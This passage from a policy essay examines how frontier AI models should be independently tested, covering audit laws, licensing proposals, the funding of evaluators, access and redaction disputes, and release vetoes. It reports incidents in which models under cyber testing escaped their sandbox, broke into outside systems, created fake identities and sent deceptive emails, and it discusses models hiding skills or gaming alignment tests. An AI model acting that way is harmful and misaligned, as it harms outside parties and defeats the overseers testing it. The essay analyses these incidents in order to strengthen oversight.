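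S.B. 813 doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the two laws as California's "new audit requirements". Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, developers need not engage an IVO to develop or deploy a model in the state. The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

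According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of S.B. 813 included an AI standards and safety commission and audits that could measure a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has no commission, and it defines an audit as covering only the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law.

Legislators also loosened A.B. 1405, whose successive versions appear in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law contains neither ban. According to the summary, auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. They can apparently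 seek one once the audit is finished. From 2029, anyone who conducts one of these audits will have to register with the state, and the public will be able to report misconduct.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). S.B. 813 partly addresses this complaint by directing the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept audits a company has already undergone for similar purposes.

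Hiring an IVO is voluntary for now, so a developer that dislikes what one might find can decline to do so. California's laws could still help a future testing mandate, which would need qualified testers from the day it took effect.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license IVOs

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the largest developers no such choice. Their IVO would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate.

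An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk, unless it proved that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Leniency might win an IVO clients for a while, but losing its licence over one bad verdict could end its business. This gives it a commercial reason to raise problems, which most of the other proposals lack.

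The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on how independent IVOs are and whether there are enough of them.

Another clause weakens these incentives. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, that led to death or serious injury. IVOs would therefore have little to fear except losing their licence, and the Under Secretary would have to be willing to revoke it. There is a case for some protection, since few firms would take on this work if a single mistake could bankrupt them.

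### A single body funded by the industry

Under Demis Hassabis's plan, frontier developers would fund a single standards body, so no developer could dismiss its tester and hire a more lenient one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has generally opposed technology regulation, but Kahn reported in July that Sacks thought such a body would be better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

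The record of FINRA, the body on which Hassabis modelled his plan, is not encouraging. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting studied the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" to warn off investors. FINRA didn't restrict any, although SLCG identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it isn't neutral, but it worked from public records.

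Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate their bonds, a system that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits hired auditors better than Hassabis's plan, because bond issuers can take their business to another rating agency. A standards body with no competitors doesn't have that problem, but it can still come to share the industry's outlook. FINRA tries to prevent this by having more public than industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues say the public representatives' own interests can change over time.

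One proposal would keep industry money out of standard-setting. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, but neutral sources would fund the people who decide what counts as safe, and institutions with a record of public service would do the evaluations. Developers would commit to both funding and model access for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw one or the other. This is a better design than a single industry-funded body, but the proposal doesn't identify a source for the neutral money.

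The proposals and laws differ most in who picks the tester and who pays.

| Proposal or law | Tester | Who picks the tester | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before release | CAISI | The law | Taxpayers |
| OpenAI, at intervals | Private body certified by CAISI | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, yearly audit | Private firm | The developer | The developer |
| Anthropic | Private evaluator | The developer, or an agency at random | Not settled; government or a common fund suggested |
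| Hassabis | One standards body | The law, eventually | Mostly frontier developers |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Private auditor | The developer | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Private auditor | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Licensed IVO | The developer | Not stated; IVOs must report their funding |
| California S.B. 813 | IVO designated by the state | The developer, if it wants one | The developer may, regardless of the result |

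### What happened when factories chose their own auditors

The best evidence on letting a company choose and pay its inspector comes from a pollution experiment in Gujarat, India, where certain industrial plants already had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a two-year trial of a different system.

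The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half to the new system, and the rest went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings had proved accurate earned more.

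Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. This more honest reporting led the plants to cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants.

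The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. This matters because legislators tend to copy the easiest part. The FRONTIER Act's audit and California's S.B. 813 both forbid fees that depend on the result but let the developer pick the auditor, so a developer that gets a bad report can hire a different auditor the next year. Anthropic's options for random assignment and a common fund are much closer to the Gujarat reforms. The Under Secretary's power to have an IVO's findings reproduced resembles the experiment's repeat measurements, although the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the checks to be regular or random.

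A second team can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney, but no instrument can show whether an AI developer's precautions are adequate, so a biased auditor of AI companies would be harder to expose. Capability evaluations, however, are easier to repeat, at least while the developer keeps the same version of the model available.

The market is also much smaller. A pollution auditor in Gujarat could replace a lost client, but a firm that specialises in frontier AI might have only five or six possible clients, so losing one would do it serious harm. On the other hand, journalists and researchers watch AI auditors closely, and a firm that approved a model shortly before a disaster would find it hard to recover. Fear of that might keep some auditors honest, although credit-rating agencies also had a great deal to lose and still damaged their reputations.

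### Which federal agency should test

To say that only government may test leaves open which part of the government should do it. Washington hasn't agreed on an answer.

Trump's June order put the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency in the lead. OpenAI wants CAISI to be the main institution, with a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. The FRONTIER Act would also use the Commerce Department, but the new Under Secretary would license IVOs. The industry-funded body the White House was considering in July would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which already supervises FINRA.

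Each candidate has part of what the job requires. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but people outside the intelligence agencies would find it hard to check its conclusions. The Securities and Exchange Commission knows how to supervise a private regulator but has no particular expertise in pathogens or software that escapes human control. CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models for different risks, but it is less protected politically than the others.

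CAISI's leadership has been unstable. According to Kahn, Chris Fall became director after the administration removed his predecessor for having once worked at Anthropic, then resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director became acting director. Kahn attributes the office's loss of influence to a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI policy. Excluding former employees of the companies CAISI tests can be a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in those companies, and an agency that refuses everyone who has worked for them will have few people left to hire. OpenAI instead suggests that AI researchers serve temporary terms in government. This would bring in expertise quickly, but the researchers may have a conflict of interest if they expect to return to the industry.

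The rivalry between agencies makes a government-only rule riskier. The June order covers only cyber capabilities, so if private testers had to withdraw now, outside testing for biological weapons and loss of control would depend largely on CAISI.

### Captured auditors and weak agencies

Private auditors and government agencies tend to fail in different ways. An auditor captured by the developers it audits issues a clean report on a dangerous model. Customers and officials then believe the model has been examined, which can leave them worse off than if there had been no audit. An underfunded agency is more likely to test late or to test only a few models. Those failures are also dangerous, but they are easier to see, and a legislature can respond by increasing the agency's funding.

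Politics can corrupt an agency's findings. Officials might go easy on a company with friends in the White House, or find fault with one that has offended the president. An administration eager to beat China in AI could also discourage its testers from finding anything that would slow a release. If only the government could test models, nobody would have an independent result to compare with the official one.

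Private testing still requires a competent agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would grant and revoke licences. Anthropic's random assignment requires officials who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. An agency too weak to test models itself might also fail to notice when its licensed auditors stop testing properly. But private testing does let a small agency oversee more tests than it could run itself, because repeating a sample of the auditors' tests takes less work than running them all.

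Using both government and private testers makes it more likely that someone will discover that a model is dangerous. A developer that had won over its private auditor would still have its model tested by the government agency, and an agency under political pressure would know that a private auditor might contradict it. The benefit shrinks if the same people move between the developers, the auditors and the agency.

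The most damaging condition on who may test is that developers choose their own tester, which they seldom state openly. The White House accord and the Illinois law both allow this, and so does even the FRONTIER Act, under which the largest developers could still choose among licence holders. A legislature could remove the condition without building a large new agency. Officials would need a list of qualified evaluators, a common fund to pay them and a way to assign them at random, which are the main things the Gujarat trial used.

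## What testers may see, keep and publish

Even if a law assigned evaluators at random and paid them from a common fund, developers would still control the models, the records and the staff who can explain them. Developers want to limit how much evaluators see and may repeat. Limits on access make it less likely that anyone will discover a dangerous model, while limits on publication mainly weaken the response to a discovery, since customers, legislators and courts can't act on findings they never hear about.

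### Why developers ask for protection

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model, train away its refusals and pass it on, and the developer can't recall the copy or switch it off. Anthropic expects skilled government hackers, among others, to try to steal weights, and argues that a model that is safe to release is still unsafe if somebody can steal it. Every extra organisation that holds the weights is another place thieves could steal them from.

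Developers also want to protect what they know about training, including which data they used, which shortcuts save computing power, and which experiments failed. A competitor who learned that a certain method works could save months of work without stealing any files. Locked rooms and isolated computers can protect model weights, but evaluators remember what they learn, so developers rely on contracts to keep them from disclosing it.

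The concern about evaluators' security is reasonable. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, described its protections, which include security tests and audits at least once a year (METR, 2026). It then had two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a large amount of its credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

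### Six levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a tester asks the model questions through an interface, much as a customer would. The tester can measure how well the model performs tasks and how firmly it refuses dangerous requests, while the developer reveals little that customers won't soon see. METR worked mainly this way when it examined Anthropic's Mythos 5 before the model's release in June 2026. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. The tasks weren't hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to give a more confident answer.

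A version with reduced safeguards helps a tester tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or is refusing to use it. It also creates more risk, because a criminal would want the same version and the model may do damage during the test.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model in similar tests created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Private testers have also made mistakes. Irregular set up an evaluation of a Meta model incorrectly, and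 the model reached the internet and broke into another company's systems.

These accidents justify strict rules on how testers isolate a model, but not withholding the version with reduced safeguards. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few vetted evaluators add little risk compared with exposure on that scale.

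The next level is access to the model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. It can show that a model suspected it was being tested or looked for a way around its instructions. Developers often hide this text from customers because competitors can use it for distillation, training a cheaper model on a better one's output. METR could read Mythos 5.1's reasoning for ten business days before the model's release (METR, 2026). This access is valuable, but the written reasoning can be incomplete because a model can reach a conclusion without writing down how.

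Internal documents, logs and interviews show what a model did outside the test and what the company did about it. Questioning Mythos would not have revealed the contractors' 133 million exchanges, which Anthropic disclosed in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Logs can also reveal incidents that the company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during cyber tests. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes a later search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

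Documents and logs contain many of a developer's trade secrets and sometimes its users' private conversations. The developer decides which documents and logs to show, unless the law gives the evaluator a right to choose. METR based its judgment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An evaluator in that position can check whether the information is consistent but would struggle to notice what is missing.

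At a higher level of access, the tester works with the weights on the developer's machines. The tester can measure activity inside the model, or retrain it to bring out abilities it doesn't show in ordinary use. This can reveal a skill the model is hiding. The tester learns the model's size and design, but the weights stay on those machines. But the developer may be able to watch the work and later train its models to pass the same tests.

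A tester who has the model's weights can work without the developer watching. But handing over the weights adds little else to what the tester can discover, and it creates a second copy that could be stolen. Developers can therefore refuse to hand them over without much harm to a testing mandate. The main exception is a test that uses classified material, which officials may be unwilling to put on a company's computers.

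### The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic propose

In its June framework, Anthropic proposes that evaluators receive the company's most capable models and unredacted versions of its risk report and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Evaluators could also ask relevant questions and would be entitled to "reasonable responses". The list doesn't include logs or a version with reduced safeguards, though Anthropic assumes in its security proposals that some outsiders will have such a version. A developer could therefore meet these terms without giving evaluators enough access.

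Anthropic's options for enforcement include a partial remedy. A government agency could find a violation if the evaluator lacked the time or access to do a sound evaluation. A developer that refused a reasonable request would then risk a penalty, which it does not today. This option is more useful than a longer list of required documents, because no legislature can predict which records will matter.

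Anthropic would bar evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, such as a model's design, cost or size. Evaluators could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer treated them. Developers could redact their own public reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but would have to note the nature of each redaction. The evaluator would then tell the public whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered.

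OpenAI's June blueprint sets looser terms on redaction. Companies would publish safety frameworks and transparency reports with "appropriate redactions to protect security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". Almost anything a company knows about its product can count as proprietary, including an embarrassing test result. The blueprint doesn't require companies to mark what they remove, and it doesn't assign anyone else to judge whether a redaction is appropriate.

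OpenAI's proposal is in some respects more open toward the government than Anthropic's. If CAISI tested a model before release, the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI doesn't call for publishing the periodic assessments that CAISI would receive. Anthropic's proposal would give the unredacted risk report to the evaluator, but not expressly to the agency that would enforce the law. Legislators could combine the two proposals, so that officials see everything and an independent evaluator tells the public whether anything important is missing.

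Both companies also want security requirements in law. OpenAI would require developers to protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal employees. Anthropic would also impose security duties on evaluators, with stricter duties for more dangerous access. This is sensible, because a university group that only sends questions to a model doesn't need the same defences as one that handles weights. But an official should decide whether an evaluator is secure enough. If the developer decided, it could get around random assignment by rejecting demanding evaluators on security grounds.

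### How METR came to review Anthropic's claims

METR's work with Anthropic shows similar terms in practice. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When Anthropic wrote a similar report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model in 2026, METR (2026) again read the unredacted text and commented on the redactions in the public version. METR could therefore tell readers whether the hidden passages mattered.

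Evaluators also catch mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence in any case. METR agreed with the company's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release.

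An evaluator that can judge redactions can still miss evidence that a developer never put in the report. In an updated review of the February report, METR (2026) said it had no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's argument relied heavily on non-public material, such as internal tests and monitoring, some of which the report only summarised. METR had seen some of this material through other work but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A rule requiring companies to mark their redactions wouldn't cover such omissions.

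Control over publication can also affect what evaluators choose to write. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read non-public evidence. When it announced the results, METR said the companies could decide which of that evidence it published but had no editorial control. METR also offered them a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without publicity.

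METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had contested redactions only when it had strong grounds, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims can be good judgment. But the admission shows that an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation may soften its findings before the company asks for changes.

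### METR's reviews in October and November 2026

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, but it called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal report, which the public couldn't read, led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

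Between 12 August and 29 October, METR also studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal performance data on released and unreleased models, along with staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the access was better than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

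Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to AI.

Anthropic's control over what METR published varied from one project to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do before publication |
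|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | The model, its written reasoning and information from Anthropic | Edit the summary, with METR approving the final text |
| Review on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part; it made no redactions |
| Study of research speed, November | Internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

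All of these terms were stricter than those Anthropic had recommended in June for a law. It wrote then that evaluators should generally be free to publish anything that wasn't confidential. The right to redact "any non-public information" covers much more than confidential information, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public.

According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free in November to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

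Readers still couldn't check much of the result. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmark scores. METR settled on a figure near two partly because of evidence it couldn't publish. Brinsa reported METR's acknowledgement that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

That reliance is a serious problem in a field with few agreed methods. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. If evaluators can publish only their verdicts, other researchers can't check the methods for flaws or develop better ones. Limits on publication can therefore also weaken later testing, though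 they do less damage where testers already agree on how to interpret a result.

In the same project, Anthropic's public summary left out the uncertainty stated in the private report, just where a small difference mattered most. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

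On 10 November, five days after METR published that review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones, so METR's review may not have been the cause. But the timing is consistent with a published verdict putting pressure on a company even when most of the evidence is secret.

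### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

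Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish the evidence. Detailed advice on speeding up AI research would help every competitor, including the careless ones, and Anthropic's chief executive has called on the industry to slow down. But that doesn't explain why no public official should see the evidence. Anthropic may have worried that the committee could publish what it received. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality would be a safer recipient, but White didn't suggest one or offer the committee a confidential reading.

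In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and in October the company gave METR such access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The critic SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that better access would make METR an effective check, arguing that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives.

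METR's reviews weaken the broadest version of this criticism, because an organisation that merely served Anthropic wouldn't have called the company's evidence inadequate. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. An evaluator who expects to find something terrible would also have to expect the company to restrict access or block publication. A law requiring companies to grant access could remove that threat, but the social ties would remain.

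### A federal framework that the public cannot read

The US government has kept the rules of its voluntary reviews secret. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework behind Trump's June order with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House. Nolan reported that the administration didn't plan to publish the framework. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

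What the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. According to Nolan, it covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the White House meeting told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logged all access, and the company's own staff could make only limited use of it. The limit on staff use could be an important safeguard, because companies often use new models internally before release. But outsiders can't confirm that the rule exists or check whether a company has followed it.

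Semafor pointed out before the meeting that companies outside the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't read. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't know whether they could submit them. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Others noted that leaving open models out could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles.

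Campaign groups object for different reasons. The September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was signed by groups ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and operational details. They argued that Congress needs the framework while it decides what to put into law. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews so that people can question its decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

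Secrecy can keep the hacking benchmark from attackers, but it is a weak safeguard against developers training a model to score just below the threshold, because officials discussed the framework with the companies that have the strongest reason to do that. The secrecy mostly affects journalists, legislators and smaller competitors, who are most likely to object if officials applied the rules unevenly.

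Secrecy would do even more damage to a compulsory system. A court could hardly fine a developer for breaking a rule that the government refused to publish. And if officials let a dangerous model through, nobody outside the process could show that they had not followed their own standard. A classified annex could keep sensitive test questions and thresholds secret, while a public document set out who must submit a model, what access testers get and what the government does with the result.

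### Which protections a mandate can afford

Developers can strongly protect their weights without making tests much less able to detect problems. For most tests, the weights can stay on the developer's machines, provided the evaluator can study them there without the developer recording the questions. A law can forbid evaluators to copy the weights and require them to take security measures in proportion to the danger of their access. Small organisations may need public money to meet those requirements, or only the largest evaluators will qualify.

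Secrecy about training methods is acceptable in most cases. A tester who finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen can publish that finding without revealing how the developer trained the model. Secrecy is harder to justify when the risk is loss of control or AI's effect on AI research, because the evidence of danger may itself be a trade secret. In those cases a law can let the developer keep the details from the public, but the evaluator and a government office should receive them.

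Limits on access would do the most damage. If evaluators can test only the finished product, or see only the records the company picks, they may never discover the danger, and the right to publish cannot make up for that. The law should guarantee evaluators a version of the model with reduced safeguards and let them choose which logs and documents to examine. They should also be free to publish that a developer refused a request, since this reveals no secret.

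A developer's right to redact does much less harm if someone with legal authority can read what it removed. Under the November 2026 terms, METR could have announced that Anthropic's risks were high, and the company could have disputed this while keeping most of the evidence hidden. Officials would then have had to decide which organisation to believe without being able to check either one's claims. A developer should be allowed to keep information from the public only if a government office can see it and overrule the redaction.

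## Whether a bad result can stop a release

Officials who can read everything a developer has redacted may still have no power to act on it. The leading developers disagree about what should happen when a model does badly on a test.

A test result is advisory if the developer may release the model anyway, and binding if the law then forbids or penalises the release. Legislators have several options between pure advice and a veto:

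1. The tester reports and the developer decides.
2. The developer must take part in testing but need not pass.
3. The developer may release a model that did badly but pays a penalty for doing so.
4. The model may go on sale until an official orders otherwise.
5. The model may not go on sale until it passes.

An order to stop and a requirement to pass a test before release both give the government legal authority to forbid, delay or reverse a release. They differ most when officials do nothing. An agency that is short of staff, or under pressure not to act, lets dangerous models through if the law relies on orders to stop, and holds up safe ones if the law requires a pass.

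A requirement to take part in testing does not necessarily mean that a bad result can stop a release. S. 2938, a Senate bill summarised in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer joined a federal testing programme. The developer would have to hand over whatever officials requested, including weights and training data, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. According to that summary, the offence is failing to cooperate, so a developer that cooperated fully would not commit it by getting an alarming result.

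### OpenAI's preference for advice

In 2023, OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS. In its June 2026 blueprint, it instead proposes that CAISI's role be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy but would have to publish the findings.

OpenAI proposes using federal purchasing to add some pressure. Government agencies would not run frontier systems on their own devices unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and would not buy products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. These restrictions would give developers a good reason to have their models tested, but no reason to do well. They depend only on whether an evaluation took place, so a model that CAISI considered dangerous would be as eligible for a government contract as a safe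 one.

Congress could fix this by extending the ban to any system that poses a severe risk its developer has not addressed. OpenAI already wants these evaluations to test systems as customers would use them, with safeguards in place, so a developer could win back the government's business by improving its safeguards.

Another part of the blueprint could make CAISI's advice matter more. Companies would have to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and face enforceable consequences for breaking their safety obligations. A developer that ignored a serious finding might be breaking one of those obligations, but the blueprint doesn't name anyone who can rule a safeguard inadequate. If Congress let a court treat CAISI's findings as evidence, the developer would still decide when to release its model, as OpenAI wants, but it could face legal consequences for ignoring CAISI.

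OpenAI also writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development, which is hard to reconcile with letting each lab decide whether to release its own models. The company would presumably answer that CAISI's findings would inform Congress, which could pass stricter rules. But Congress takes months or years to pass a law, so a developer could release a model well before any new rules applied.

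The Institute for Security and Technology, a Washington think tank, argues in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the blueprint's apparent list of duties is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. This is a little unfair where CAISI is concerned, since OpenAI says plainly that the office needs money, staff and expertise before it can run compulsory evaluations. But because CAISI still needs these resources, a developer could support the blueprint today without facing even an advisory result for some time.

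### Anthropic's list of options

In an essay, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to stop or reverse releases. The framework that Anthropic published alongside it is more tentative. In it, the company says there should "ultimately" be a way to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models, then offers a range of options and suggests that legislators could start with a lighter approach. People often summarise Anthropic's position as a request for a government veto, and in June Axios ran the headline "Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI", but this describes Amodei's essay better than the framework.

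Apart from these options, the framework recommends three measures under any system of enforcement: a ban on false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. The penalties apply to a developer that skips a required evaluation, doesn't publish a safety framework or fails to report an incident, but not to one that meets these requirements and then releases a dangerous model. A legislature could therefore adopt every enforcement measure Anthropic firmly recommends without attaching direct consequences to test results.

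Under the optional measures, a government agency would review a developer's reports and those of its independent evaluator. It could act on four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

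The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

These powers are narrower than the one in Amodei's essay. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and the ban covers "further" models. If an evaluator found before launch that a new model was dangerous, the agency could apparently fine the developer after the release or block its next model. It could stop that launch only if the developer already had an uncorrected violation. Anthropic may not have intended this, since the framework is a policy outline and not a draft statute, but legislators who wanted the power Amodei described would have to add it.

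Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to ask a court to impose any remedy, with a fast track or temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent. It might have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions through expedited court review. The most restrictive option would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

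That last restriction would make the evaluator's opinion decisive. If a qualified and independent evaluator wrongly cleared a model, officials who knew the evaluator was wrong could do nothing. The restriction would have much less effect if a government agency eventually took over from private evaluators, as Anthropic hopes, because the government's own assessment would then be the finding that triggers a remedy.

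Legislators can combine these options freely. One combination would let the agency restrict dangerous models immediately and defend its decision in court later. Another would let it do little more than sue for fines. Anthropic presents both as acceptable, so legislators can learn little from its support for "the power to block" until the company says which combination it would back.

### A test that a model must pass

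Of the three, Hassabis proposes the strictest final arrangement. He would eventually keep a model off the US market until it passed the standards body's tests. While testing remained voluntary, however, a developer could ignore a bad result or decline the test.

Hassabis doesn't explain what a model would need to do to pass. A test of hacking ability has no obvious pass mark, because the skill that helps a criminal break into a network also helps its owner find the weaknesses first. The pass mark would have to depend on the model's safeguards and on who could use it, and the standards body would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if things became serious enough.

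Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also wants models to pass an evaluation before public release. It insists that the government have final authority to set and enforce the standards, and wants Congress to direct agencies to penalise developers that don't deal with frontier risks. The body Hassabis proposes would work under federal oversight but get most of its money from industry, so the two proposals could require the same test while having very different people set the pass mark.

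### How the government blocked models in June 2026

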